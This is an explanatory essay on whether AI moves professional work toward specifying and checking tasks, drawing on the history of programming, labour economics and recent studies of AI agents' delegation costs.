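# Whether AI shifts professional work toward problem translation, and what that means for the value of human workers

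## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Problem translation is the work of turning a vague business need into a definite task, with a goal, limits and a test of success. Researchers more often call it problem formulation, framing or specification. AI systems now do much of the writing, coding and analysis that professionals used to do, and many consultants, executives and academics have concluded that employers will come to value professionals mainly for problem translation.

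In *What is the future of work?*, published by the World Economic Forum in June 2026, Ono gives the example of a demand forecast. Say a manufacturer keeps running out of some products while others pile up. Before anyone can forecast demand, someone has to decide how far ahead to forecast, what level of service customers should get, what the suppliers can deliver and how often the company can accept running out of stock. *Specifying* is stating all this to the person or system that will produce the forecast. *Execution* is carrying out the specified task, which here means pulling the sales records, fitting a model and producing the numbers. *Checking* is judging whether the result is correct and meets the need. In this case it also leads to a decision, since someone must say whether the numbers should change what the company buys, makes or promises its customers. In Ono's account, AI takes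 over the execution, and people keep the work that comes before and after it.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim is that what makes a professional worth employing, and worth paying well, moves from doing the work to specifying it. Ono holds a version of this, in which "human value" moves to framing the problem, setting the conditions for the AI system, reviewing its output and deciding what to do next. The weak form is only that specifying takes up a larger share of the working week. The two are easy to confuse, but one can be true without the other.

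Suppose an analyst spends a 40-hour week on one forecast, with 10 hours of specifying, 24 of execution and 6 of checking. An AI system cuts execution to 4 hours and changes nothing else. The forecast now takes 20 hours, and specifying has risen from 25% to 50% of that time, though it still takes 10 hours. Now suppose the system also helps draft the specification, cutting that work to 8 hours. Specifying still makes up 44% of the time, well above the original 25%, even though it takes fewer hours. Total hours then depend on how many forecasts the company wants. Two a week would require 16 hours of specifying, while one would require only about half of the analyst's time overall.

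This arithmetic does not determine what the analyst earns. Pay and employment can move in opposite directions, as the economists Autor and Thompson show in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) with two American clerical jobs that were both full of routine work forty years ago. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen by 39% while their employment fell by 32%, and inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13% while their employment grew by 175%. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks were automated. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, leaving difficult reconciliations that fewer people can do. Scanners and inventory systems took over the inventory clerks' tracking and pricing calculations, leaving counting and stocking, which many more people can do. Thompson gave MIT Sloan a similar example, in which satellite navigation made taxi drivers'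 knowledge of the streets unnecessary, so wages fell and many more people became drivers. In Autor and Thompson's model in *Expertise* (2025), pay depends on whether the tasks that remain in a job need more or less expertise than before.

So an analyst who comes to spend most of the week specifying problems could end up like the accounting clerk, if defining a good forecast takes rare knowledge of the business, or like the inventory clerk, if any competent manager can do it once nobody needs to know statistics.

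### Earlier versions of the idea

The split between people who define a problem and people who prepare it for a machine is as old as electronic computing. *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over* (Ensmenger, 2003) traces it to the late 1940s, when Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann wrote the first textbooks on programming. They described six steps. A "planner", usually a scientist or engineer, would conceptualise the problem, analyse it numerically and design the algorithm. A low-status "coder", usually a woman, would then write the algorithm in a form the machine could read. In practice, coders often had to go back to the mathematics of the problem to finish the coding, and some scientists left all six steps to them. Ensmenger concludes that Goldstine and von Neumann described the division of labour they would have preferred.

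In *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Officeworkers*, a US Labor Department bulletin, Paschell and Willis (1958) still described the work as divided among a systems analyst who devised the broad outline of a plan, a programmer who wrote the detailed instructions, and a coding clerk who converted those instructions into machine code. But they added that in some companies one person was both analyst and programmer, and that many companies employed no coding clerks.

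The nearest precedent for this claim is the automation of the coding clerk's work. FORTRAN and COBOL, programming languages of the 1950s, let people write instructions in a form closer to algebra or English and left the conversion to the computer. Their promoters hoped to do without skilled programmers. According to Ensmenger, the languages instead raised programmers' status, because they removed tedious work and left more time for design and analysis. The industry analyst Willis Ware estimated in 1965 that analysing and defining the problem took at least half of the hours in a programming project. *Computer Manpower Outlook* (Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues, 1974) forecast that the number of systems analysts in the United States would grow by about 60% over the decade, and the number of programmers by 40%. It projected that easier languages would moderate the growth in programming jobs.

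The people who gained status were programmers, who both specified and executed the work. People who only specified had a harder time. The historian Thomas Haigh has studied the "systems men" of the 1950s, staff experts who redesigned their companies' administrative procedures. They complained that their department was the most likely to be cut first when business was bad. A British practitioner warned in 1959 that the computer programmer had "learned a secret language", while the systems man had nothing to offer that was not "the everyday currency of everyone else in business". Meanwhile, a shortage of experienced computer staff was pushing up their pay. The systems men responded by attaching themselves to the computer, and over the following decade their departments largely merged with the computing departments. Haigh's evidence concerns status more than wages, but it gives some reason to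 doubt that specifying will pay well by itself.

The idea came back with machine learning. Deloitte's *Reconstructing work* (2017) proposed organising jobs around problems. People would define the problem, machines would help find a solution, and people would check that it was acceptable. In its example, a client wants a happy retirement, which is too vague a goal for an automated investment adviser. Someone first has to help the client work out what would make them happy, what they can afford and which habits they would change, and then turn the answers into investment goals, income streams and a risk appetite that the software can use. Deloitte gave people this role because, it argued, technology needs "its terms specified and objectives clearly articulated". That was a fair description of software in 2017, and much of the argument depends on how far it is still true.

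A year later the consulting firm McKinsey gave the position between business and data science a job title. *Analytics translator*, by Henke, Levine and McInerney, described someone who helps managers choose which problems are worth solving, explains the goals to the data scientists and makes sure the business can use the result. Translators did not need to be able to build models. By far their most important skill was domain knowledge, so the article advised companies to train their own employees, who already knew the company, for the role. It also cited a McKinsey estimate that US demand for translators might reach two to four million by 2026. In September 2022, TDWI's *Coming Soon to Analytics Teams* was still introducing the role to data professionals as something on its way. Although a headline doesn't measure employment, this one does not suggest that the occupation was well on its way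 to millions of jobs.

After ChatGPT came out, prompt engineering, or finding the wording that gets the best answer out of a model, briefly looked like a possible job of the future. Oguz Acar, a professor of marketing, has argued since June 2023 that this skill would not last but that problem formulation would. Acar explains in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* that prompt engineering refines the query, while problem formulation settles what to ask in the first place. For example, a company with falling sales might ask an AI system for a brilliant advertising campaign and get one, when the real problem is a flaw in the product. Acar expects prompt engineering to fade because AI systems are getting better at understanding what users intend and at writing prompts themselves. This argument may also apply to problem formulation, since one of the methods Acar cites has the AI system draw out the user's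 preferences, which is a first step in formulating the problem.

Ono's article applies the idea to work with AI agents and divides that work between an "AI work architect", who turns a business problem into objectives, constraints and decision rights, and an "AI steward", who reviews the results. Ono, who runs a company in Japan, presents this as a description of where work is going but gives no figures on time or pay to support it.

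### The task view of work

Economists usually study such claims by treating a job as a bundle of tasks. A radiologist reads scans, but also talks to patients, confers with other doctors and manages staff, so a machine that reads scans takes over one of these tasks. Sako (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Professional Work*, divides legal advice into defining the client's problem, reviewing the documents and explaining the result to the client, and expects machines to take over the document review. Published estimates of the proportion of jobs open to automation have ranged from 9% to 47% and even 96%, and Sako attributes much of the spread to different ways of adding tasks up into jobs.

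The usual list of tasks is O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of the tasks and activities in each occupation. The entry for systems analysts on O*NET OnLine includes conferring with clients about what a program should do and defining the goals of the system, which is problem translation. It also includes writing code. An entry like this shows that the same job involves both specifying and execution, but not how an analyst's hours divide between them. That division can therefore change, which is called *task reallocation*, while the list stays the same.

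*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes a *displacement effect* when machines take over tasks that people used to do. This always lowers labour's share of the value produced, and may lower demand for labour even while productivity rises. A *reinstatement effect* works in the opposite direction when new tasks appear at which people have the advantage. The weak claim needs only displacement, because when machines take over execution, everything else makes up a larger share of the work people do. The strong claim is easier to defend if specifying for AI systems counts as a new task, but Ware's 1965 estimate is a reason for doubt, since people were already spending half their hours on something very similar. Whether the task is new also affects pay. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* explains that new kinds of work pay better because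 they require novel and scarce expertise, an advantage that more of an existing kind of work lacks.

AI is a *complement* to a skill if it makes the skill more valuable and a *substitute* if it makes the skill less valuable. The same tool can be both. Autor and Thompson point out that a coding tool takes over routine work, which lets a senior engineer concentrate on design but removes the valuable part of a junior engineer's job. Asking whether AI complements "professionals" is therefore too coarse. The question has to be about a particular skill, such as *domain expertise*, which is working knowledge of the field a problem comes from, as distinct from skill with the tool.

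Some of that expertise is *tacit knowledge*, meaning things people know how to do but have not written down and may be unable to state. Autor and Thompson quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge long protected jobs from automation, because programmers had to spell out every step in advance, and nobody can do that for a task like recognising a face. In problem translation, it may keep good specifiers rare, because an experienced planner can sense that a forecast horizon is wrong when a newcomer cannot, and that sense is hard to put into words for a machine. But modern AI learns from examples and needs no stated rules, so it can pick up part of what the planner never managed to say.

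How much a person has to specify in advance depends on the kind of system. An *AI assistant* answers or drafts step by step while the person directs each step. An *AI agent* is given an outcome, then plans and carries out many steps on its own. With an assistant, the analyst can ask for a rough forecast, dislike it, and only then realise that the horizon should have been longer. An agent will make its own choice about anything the analyst leaves open. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), all OpenAI employees or contractors, treat ChatGPT as conversational and the company's Codex tool as agentic, though they acknowledge that the line is blurred. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex called on an outside tool such as a file system or a browser, compared with 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT. Among business customers, Codex produced 63.3% of the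 two products' combined output, though only 17.3% of those users had used it in the previous four weeks. Delegation to agents is thus already heavy, but a minority of users does most of it.

### What the strong claim needs

In these terms the strong claim depends on four premises.

1. As AI takes over execution, professionals' work moves to specifying.
2. People keep that work, because AI systems do not come to do it as well and as cheaply.
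3. The ability to specify well is scarce relative to the demand for it, so employers pay well for it.
4. People can learn that ability, and keep it, without doing the execution themselves.

The weak claim requires only that professional work shift toward problem translation and that people keep doing that work. It doesn't cover scarcity or training. Even the shift is less certain than it seems, because Deloitte and Ono both assign people the start and end of the process, and the time saved on execution could go mostly into checking. That job would differ from the one the claim describes and might be duller.

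The systems men failed because their skill did not seem scarce. Companies needed somebody to work out what their office systems should do, but employers won't pay much for a skill that most managers believe they already have.

Betty Jean Jennings, who programmed the early computer ENIAC in the 1940s, said that she and her fellow coders could diagnose faults as well as the engineers because they knew both the application and the machine. They had gained that knowledge by doing work that the planners thought beneath them. If specifying work well still depends on years of execution, handing execution to machines may bring *deskilling*, a loss of skill or of the need for it. It could also make the strong claim true for only one generation, because today's experienced professionals might earn more for their judgement when so few younger people would have the same training. Autor and Thompson expect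 apprenticeships, residencies, simulators and similar training to replace the lost experience wherever the experts they produce are valuable enough. Somebody would have to pay for this, whereas employers now get much of that training as a by-product of junior staff doing useful work.

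## What translating a problem for an AI system involves

Suppose a manager at a company that delivers coffee to offices asks an AI agent, "Why are we losing customers?" The agent can read the order records and will produce a report in minutes. But the question is vague, and the agent will guess at anything the manager doesn't specify.

Guides to data analysis have tended to cover this part of the work only briefly. In the first phase of CRISP-DM, the most widely adopted guide, the analyst has to learn what the business wants and then "convert" it into a data problem. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, call that description "underspecified in the extreme". The conversion is easier to follow when divided into six steps, although people move back and forth between them.

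### From a question to a task

The first step is to choose the right problem. A manager may have seen sales fall and assumed that customers were leaving, when in fact no more are leaving than usual but fewer new ones are signing up. A careful study of departures would then be wasted. To avoid this, someone has to think to compare how many customers are joining and leaving with the usual numbers.

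Next, the analyst has to find out what the manager will use the answer for. Suppose the company can afford either a discount or a second delivery van. The analysis then needs to separate the effects of price and delivery, and a finding about the coffee's flavour would be little help even if it were true. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) proposes a way to test AI systems that answer questions from company data, grading them partly on whether they understood the decision behind the question.

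Defining the terms can change the answer completely. Here is the coffee company's first quarter, with invented numbers. The company had 10,000 customers. On 1 January it raised the price for 2,000 of them, and a different 2,000 had suffered late deliveries in December. A "lost" customer could be one that closed its account, or one that ordered nothing all quarter. (Everyone who closed an account did so in the first days of January, before ordering anything, so the last column includes the one before it.)

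| Customers | Number | Closed their account | Ordered nothing all quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise | 2,000 | 240 (12%) | 300 (15%) |
| Late deliveries | 2,000 | 40 (2%) | 600 (30%) |
| Neither | 6,000 | 120 (2%) | 600 (10%) |
| All | 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 1,500 (15%) |

By the first definition, the company lost 4% of its customers, and the price rise looks responsible. Customers who faced it left at six times the rate of everyone else, while late deliveries made no difference. By the second definition, the company lost 15%, and late deliveries look like the main problem. This could easily happen if the new price came with a contract to sign, which prompted unhappy customers to close their accounts, while those tired of waiting for their coffee just bought it elsewhere. Both calculations are correct, but the closed accounts alone would lead a manager to pay for the discount, and the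 missing orders alone would lead them to buy the van.

A usable definition therefore takes more than a phrase. *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis* (2026) lists what an AI agent should state before it calculates an ambiguous measure: the unit, who counts, the numerator and denominator, the dates, and how to group and weight the results. At the coffee company, somebody has to say whether a firm with five offices is one customer or five, and whether a closed office counts as lost. Colleagues may already disagree about this. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns that teams at video-game companies may define "churn" (the loss of customers) inconsistently, and that an agent can then mix up their denominators without anyone noticing.

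In *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) tested what happens when nobody supplies the definitions. They gave 236 questions about finance, staffing and public safety to an agent built on GPT-4o, which turned each one into a database query. In 153 cases the query ran without error but measured something other than what the question asked. When asked about "recurring overdrafts", for example, the agent looked for any balance below zero. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably avoid that mistake, since doing so only requires knowing what "recurring" means. But 19% of the failures involved terms that an outside rule defines, such as a "reportable" transaction. The agent made up a threshold, and even a much better model could not work out the real one from the transactions alone. "Lost customer" is closer to this kind of term, because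 its meaning depends on what the company has decided to care about.

The manager also has to set limits. Without them, the agent might email former customers to ask why they left, or tidy up duplicate records in the live database. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and wrote one complete version of each and six in which the goal, the context or the limits were vague or missing. They ran these 20,160 times, using five models. With a vague or missing goal, completion fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask a question and got no reply. With vague or missing limits, completion fell by only 2 points, but the proportion of runs that respected the limits fell by 73 points. A large fall was likely, since Huang and colleagues scored the agents on rules that some of them had never seen. Still, a manager may overlook a missing limit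 because the agent delivers a finished report that looks normal, whereas a missing goal often leaves the work unfinished.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports a similar result across 69 families of system-administration tasks. Agents changed the wrong system mainly because instructions were unclear about which one to change. Cues about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect.

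Breaking the task up can prevent errors that a single broad request makes more likely. *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis* advises agents to separate changes in a group's makeup from changes within its subgroups. Suppose the coffee company loses 20% of its small offices and 5% of its large ones every year. If small offices grow from a third of its customers to two thirds, the overall loss rate rises from 10% to 15%, even though offices of each size are no more likely to leave than before. An analyst who asks for the rates by office size before asking for causes will notice this, and may save the company the cost of both the discount and the van.

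The last step is to state what counts as done. "A report on customer losses" is a poor test because any report on the subject would pass. A better test would require loss rates under both definitions, totals that match the finance department's customer count, and a comparison of the revenue lost after price rises with the revenue lost after late deliveries. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, suggests checking whether a software specification is clear enough by giving it to two engineers, or two AI models, and seeing whether the results agree. If the same check on the customer report produced loss rates of 4% and 15%, the specification would need more work.

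### Where problem translation ends

Rewording a prompt is not translating a problem if the same answers would still count as right. For example, "Explain our customer losses" and "Think carefully about why customers leave" set the same task, but replacing "closed accounts" with "inactive accounts" changes the task.

Some instructions are hard to classify because one model needs them and another doesn't. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested 60 requirements that a developer might have for an AI product, such as that a travel adviser should warn about the weather. Models from 2024 and early 2025 met 41% of the unstated requirements almost every time. They did better on format (71%) than on requirements that apply only in certain situations (23%). But when the prompt didn't ask for text that readers could skim, an updated version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to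 produce it than the previous version. So the same line in a prompt could be close to padding for one version of a model and necessary for the next. It seems best to count such a line as translation in both cases, since somebody had to know that the readers would want to skim.

Problem translation also differs from deciding which goals to pursue. The coffee company might be content to lose small offices that cost more to serve than they bring in. The analyst can raise that choice but not settle it. In practice the two tasks are hard to separate, as a case from Passi and Barocas shows. One of them spent six months with a corporate data science team that worked with a subsidiary the researchers call CarCorp. CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. A project manager wanted the dealers to keep buying, and so asked for better leads.

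The staff agreed that a good lead was a person the dealer could finance. But few dealers shared their lending decisions, so the team turned to credit scores. It had these for only about 10% of the leads, and only as ranges. According to market analysis and some word of mouth, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan, so the team defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. The model did little better than chance on scores near 500, and the company halted the project.

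Each of these moves was a sensible response to the available data, but together they turned a wish to keep dealers happy into a rule for sorting borrowers. Passi and Barocas found that people rarely make such choices with ethics explicitly in mind. Whoever translates the problem therefore has more say in what the company pursues than the job description suggests. That may make the work valuable, but it may also give senior managers a reason to keep it for themselves.

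A workable rule is to count judging a result against the existing test as checking, and changing the test as translation. Suppose the manager reads that the company lost 4% of its customers, remembers how quiet the warehouse has been, and realises that "lost" should have included customers who simply stopped ordering. The manager started by checking the report and ended up redefining the problem. A person can do both checking and translation within a minute, which makes it hard to measure the time each one takes. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects and asked them to draw how they worked. In an older model of how people supervise machines such as autopilots, the supervisor plans, then teaches the machine, then monitors it. In the sequence that Park and colleagues drew up for coding agents,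 teaching generally comes after review, which suggests that developers explain part of what they want only after seeing a result.

### Does an exact instruction amount to a program?

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, a note from the late 1970s, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra doubted that instructing computers in ordinary language would make anyone's life easier. He argued that giving the machine more of the work would not necessarily leave less for the person, because communication between the two is itself work, and changing how they communicate can add to the work on both sides. Formal notation also helps the person who uses it, because its few simple rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. For instance, a manager and an analyst can agree on the words "lost customer" while meaning different things, but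 to write a database query, the analyst has to name a column and a date.

If this is right, writing an English instruction that leaves nothing open must be about as demanding as writing a program. The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez makes that argument against coding agents in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026). Gonzalez's main example is Symphony, an OpenAI project whose specification is supposed to be enough for an agent to build the program. Much of the specification consists of database fields, formulas and code. Yet when Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from it in the programming language Haskell, the resulting program had several bugs. Even after fixes, the program made no progress on a request to create an empty code repository.

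This was a single attempt, in a less common language. The specification was also only a sixth as long as the finished program OpenAI published with it. Gonzalez considers that long, but it leaves the agent much to fill in.

Monperrus had more success with a much shorter text. Claude Code turned a 926-word specification into a working coding agent, and that agent then built another working version of itself from the same specification. An AI model had also written the specification. But the program was simple, and current models probably know that kind of program well. Monperrus leaves open whether the method extends to specifications of 10,000 or 100,000 words, though one company has published a specification of about 34,900 words for a similar purpose.

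Dijkstra's argument holds for instructions that leave nothing open, but few tasks need such instructions. If the manager doesn't care what colour the charts are, an agent can save the manager some work by picking any sensible colour. Brooker (2025), in *On the success of 'natural language programming'*, points out that people have always ordered software with incomplete instructions and settled the details in conversation. For example, a customer asks for a daily average, and the programmer asks whether that means the mean or the median. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, would return to exact notation where the law, security or other parts of a system depend on a precise answer.

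Gaps still cause problems when there is only one right way to fill them and only the company knows it. A sensible agent might report both the 4% and the 15%, or ask which one the manager meant. Either would help, but the manager would still have to choose.

### What the builders know

The computer scientist Peter Naur thought that even very good documents leave out the most important part of a program. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding of how the program deals with the world, which he calls a theory. People who have the theory can say what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify why it is the way it is, and see how to change it when circumstances change.

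Naur based this partly on the history of a compiler, a program that converts code into a form the machine can run. A second team extending the compiler received the full code, extensive documentation and advice from the team that wrote it. In several major cases, the second team proposed additions that made no use of features described at length in the documentation and would have ruined the design. The original team saw the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over without the original team's help, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless. Naur concluded that recovering a program's theory from its documents alone is "strictly impossible".

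The same thing can happen to a definition. The coffee company's analyst may have chosen a quarter without orders as the cut-off because offices normally order every month. If the company starts supplying ski hotels, which buy coffee only in winter, the analyst will see that the definition no longer works, but someone who has only the written definition may report every summer that the hotels have left.

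Some recent work on AI agents takes the opposite view. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that coding agents retain nothing between sessions, so a program's theory must be kept outside them, mainly in the code. This is a good reason to put the theory in the code, but it doesn't show that all of it will fit. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) holds that well-written prose can convey a program's theory very effectively. This is plausible for the coffee company, since one sentence explaining why the cut-off is a quarter would prevent most of the trouble with the hotels. Naur's second team had the relevant documentation but failed to use it. An agent can reread the documents for every task, so some of the failure Naur blamed on documents may have been due to their readers' limits.

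Naur's deeper reason was that changing a program well requires seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than the resemblance between two faces. Seeing them takes tacit knowledge, and AI systems can now learn some of it from examples. But an agent may still lack examples from this company, such as the complaint that a driver heard in person or the discount that failed three years ago. People who know about these things keep an advantage as long as nobody writes them down.

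Naur recommended throwing a program away once the people who understood it have gone, and letting a new team solve the problem afresh. AI agents have made this advice easier to follow because rewriting a program now takes far less work, but somebody still has to understand the problem.

### Does spelling things out improve the work?

In an experiment at Microsoft Research, published in October as *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tested whether making people state their goals is a waste of effort, given how much AI systems can fill in. They had 297 workers write two briefs each with the help of GPT-5.3, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid work for a client. For the first brief, about half the workers used an ordinary chat window next to an editable document. The others also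 had to fill in panels before the AI system wrote a draft. In one panel, they entered the message, the reader, the result they wanted, the main objective and the scope. The next offered ways to divide up the analysis and structure the text. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

The panels raised scores on the first brief by 0.29 standard deviations, a small effect. On the second brief, the workers who had used them earlier still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher. An AI model did the scoring, and it agreed only moderately with human raters. But on the 107 briefs used to compare the two, the human raters saw a larger advantage, especially in how feasible the proposals were. The human raters read the briefs with headings and layout intact, so presentation may account for part of the difference.

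Workers who had used the panels also wrote better prompts for the second brief. Their prompts scored 14.4 out of 39 for clear goals and division of the task, against 11.1 for the others, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. Three days later, 65% of them could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others, and 54% could name the topic of their second, compared with 38%. But only about half the participants answered this follow-up, and the size of the effect is very uncertain. Naming a topic is also an easy test of whether people remember their own work.

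Workers who used the panels rated the AI system 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale, felt less in control and found the work more demanding. Their first brief took 28 minutes instead of 16. Even with a bonus for the best briefs, 40% of all participants pasted much of the task text as their prompt for the second brief. Many people would apparently rather skip specifying the problem, even though that may be where their value will lie.

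It's hard to say how much of the benefit came from the workers' own thinking, because the AI system generated the options in the panels. The gains on the second brief suggest that some of it did. Kewenig and colleagues also tested goal-setting and task division only together, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

*Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) studied a more formal way of spelling out a task. A delegation contract states the task, what the agent may touch, what it must return and how someone will judge the result. In 64 runs, Claude agents did ten small jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a missing test, on a program of about 600 lines. Some agents got a contract, and others got a request like one a competent colleague would write. Three AI reviewers graded each run, for a total of 192 reviews, without knowing which instructions the agent had received.

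The contracts made the work easier to review but did not affect correctness, since every run passed the hidden tests and no agent went outside its limits. The average score for whether the agent had supplied enough evidence rose from 3.9 to 4.7 on a five-point scale. Agents listed the files they had changed, with reasons, in 93% of runs with a contract and 7% of runs without one. They reported known limitations in 80% of runs with a contract and in none without. Agents described the remaining risks only when a stricter contract, tried by Schmalbach in four runs, required it. The weaker of the two models benefited more.

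These jobs were too easy to show whether a contract prevents mistakes. The ordinary requests were also well written and contained the same information about the task, so the trial compared two ways of writing down a problem that someone had already translated. Agents with a contract took about 12 seconds longer per job, an increase of 38%. The extra time would be worthwhile if it saved a person even one minute of review, but Schmalbach did not measure review time, and the reviewers were AI models from the same family as the agents.

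## Why cheaper execution leaves people with specifying and checking

A manager who wants one figure from the order records can get it from a chatbot in seconds, less time than it would take to write a careful brief for an AI agent. For a full study of why customers leave, the brief is worth writing, because it takes about as long to write whether the agent then works through ten steps or two hundred. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) build a simple model on this difference in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*.

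### A fixed cost and a cost per step

In the model, a task of s steps costs

C = f + m·s

where f is a fixed cost, covering the work of specifying the task and reviewing the result, and m is the cost of each step. Yang and colleagues assume that an agent has a higher f than a conversational assistant, because the person has to explain and check a whole job at once. They also assume that it has a lower m, because the machine carries out the steps. The agent is then cheaper only for tasks longer than

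s∗ = (f_agent − f_chat) / (m_chat − m_agent)

The numerator is the extra fixed cost of using the agent and the denominator is what the agent saves on each step, so s∗ is the number of steps at which the savings equal the extra cost.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that f is 16 minutes with the agent and 1 minute with the assistant, while m is 1 minute with the agent and 4 minutes with the assistant. Then s∗ is 15 divided by 3, or 5 steps. A 40-step task takes 161 minutes with the assistant and 56 with the agent, and specifying and checking take up 16 of those 56 minutes, or 29%. If a better agent cuts m to 0.1 minutes, the same task takes 20 minutes, and specifying and checking take up 80% of that time.

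As in the earlier forecasting example, specifying and checking make up a larger share of the time spent on each task, but they still take 16 minutes per task, so the total grows only if the analyst takes on more tasks. In the 56 minutes that one task used to take, the analyst could now finish 2.8 tasks and would spend 45 of those minutes specifying and checking.

Yang and colleagues give an example in which the extra tasks do appear. A user has a budget of 87 units and four possible tasks, of 1, 2, 3 and 10 steps. With only an assistant, the best choice is to do the 2-step and 3-step tasks, which use the whole budget, including 2 units of fixed costs. If the user also has an agent, the same budget covers all four tasks, and fixed costs rise to 55 units. The 10-step task takes 28 units with the agent, compared with 171 with the assistant.

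Yang and colleagues chose these numbers as an illustration, and the result depends on the user having more worthwhile tasks than the budget could cover. That is true of a company with a long list of unanswered questions about its customers, but not of one that needs a single forecast a month.

### Perplexity's data

Perplexity sells both a conversational assistant, Search, and an agent, Computer, which it released in February 2026. Yang and colleagues sampled 10,000 pairs of sessions from the next three months in which the same person had sent almost exactly the same opening request to both products. They kept only the pairs in which Computer had acted in some way, such as running code or creating a file. On average, Computer worked for 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. The medians were 9 minutes for Computer and 14 seconds for Search.

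Those are measured times, but the paper's other main result, that the agent cuts an average task from 269 minutes to 36, is an estimate, because nobody timed people doing the tasks. Yang and colleagues calculated the 269 minutes by counting the agent's actions and assuming how long a skilled person with Search would need for each, such as 15 minutes to write a new file or 5 to run a command. They then added a flat 10 minutes of human oversight to the agent's 26 to get 36. An AI model given only the requests estimated the manual work at 227 minutes, which is reasonably close to 269.

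The time saving is fairly safe, since oversight would have to take about four hours per task to cancel it. But the study assumed the 10 minutes of oversight, which are f, the part that matters most for problem translation. If people do something else while the agent runs, those 10 minutes are also all the time they still spend on the task. The data therefore can't show how much specifying and checking remain. Yang and colleagues also find that the agent saves more time on longer tasks. Their main estimate almost had to show this, because it adds up the human minutes action by action, but the AI model's estimates don't have this problem and show the same pattern.

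The paper's one rough measure of f is how much people typed. The median was 652 characters in a Computer session and 448 in a Search session. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that delegating a whole job needs more explanation up front. But the opening requests in each pair were nearly identical, so almost all the extra typing must have come later, after the agent had produced something. This fits Park and colleagues' observation that developers explained part of what they wanted only after looking at a result. The count also leaves out the time people spent reading and checking.

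For 1,000 pairs in which both sessions had follow-ups, an AI model sorted the 15,507 follow-up messages by type.

| Type of follow-up | Search | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the result | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| New subtask | 17.0% | 16.5% |
| Extension of the result | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Revision | 13.9% | 14.1% |
| Verification | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Supplying data | 8.4% | 8.5% |
| Confirming, retrying or asking for a format | 11.6% | 9.9% |
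| Unclassified | 3.5% | 4.3% |

The paper's abstract describes this as a shift toward "higher-order work such as verification and extension". Messages did shift that way, but no type's share changed by as much as two percentage points. The number of messages changed more, with people sending 19% more follow-ups to Computer than to Search, so requests for verification rose from about 69 to 88 per hundred sessions, and requests for extensions from about 89 to 119. An extension asks for something new, so it involves some specifying. Computer also paused for the user in 38% of sessions, compared with 0.8% for Search, mostly to get approval or to ask what the user meant.

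Some evidence suggests that people attempt more when execution takes little effort. After people started using Computer, they sent about one more Search request per day than similar people who had not. Users' requests fell outside their apparent occupation 59% of the time on Computer, compared with 50% on Search. In addition, 23% of Computer requests involved a work activity that did not appear in a sample of the same people's Search requests. Yang, in a shorter article also called *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, writes that agents let people attempt tasks that are "costly to produce but relatively easy to verify". If so, f partly determines which jobs people hand over. However, these figures count requests, not working hours, and the first users of a new paid product are likely to be unusually keen to try things.

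Perplexity also has an interest in the results. Three of the study's four authors work for the company, and the study compares only Perplexity products, according to *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land. The article contrasts the study with one from November 2025 by Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, which found that automating work with AI could slow people down by 17.7% once verification time was included. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but the result shows that f can be large enough to cancel the whole saving.

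### The instructions between steps

The model assumes people specify each task once. With a chat assistant, they also specify as they go, and the model includes that work in m. Suppose people spend one of the four minutes per step in the earlier example telling the assistant what to do next. A 40-step task then includes at least 40 minutes of specifying with the assistant and at most 16 with the agent. Moving to an agent would cut specifying time by more than half, even if its share of the total rose slightly.

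*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models how these in-between instructions disappear. Its example is a data scientist whose work has five steps: defining the business question, fetching the data, building the analysis, drafting the report and presenting the findings. If an AI system does only one of these steps, the data scientist has to specify that step and check the result. But the system can also do several consecutive steps, which the paper calls a chain, and then the data scientist checks only the last one. When fetching, analysing and drafting form a chain, nobody checks the data before the analysis begins or gives separate instructions for the analysis, so the data scientist no longer spends any time on fetching or analysing.

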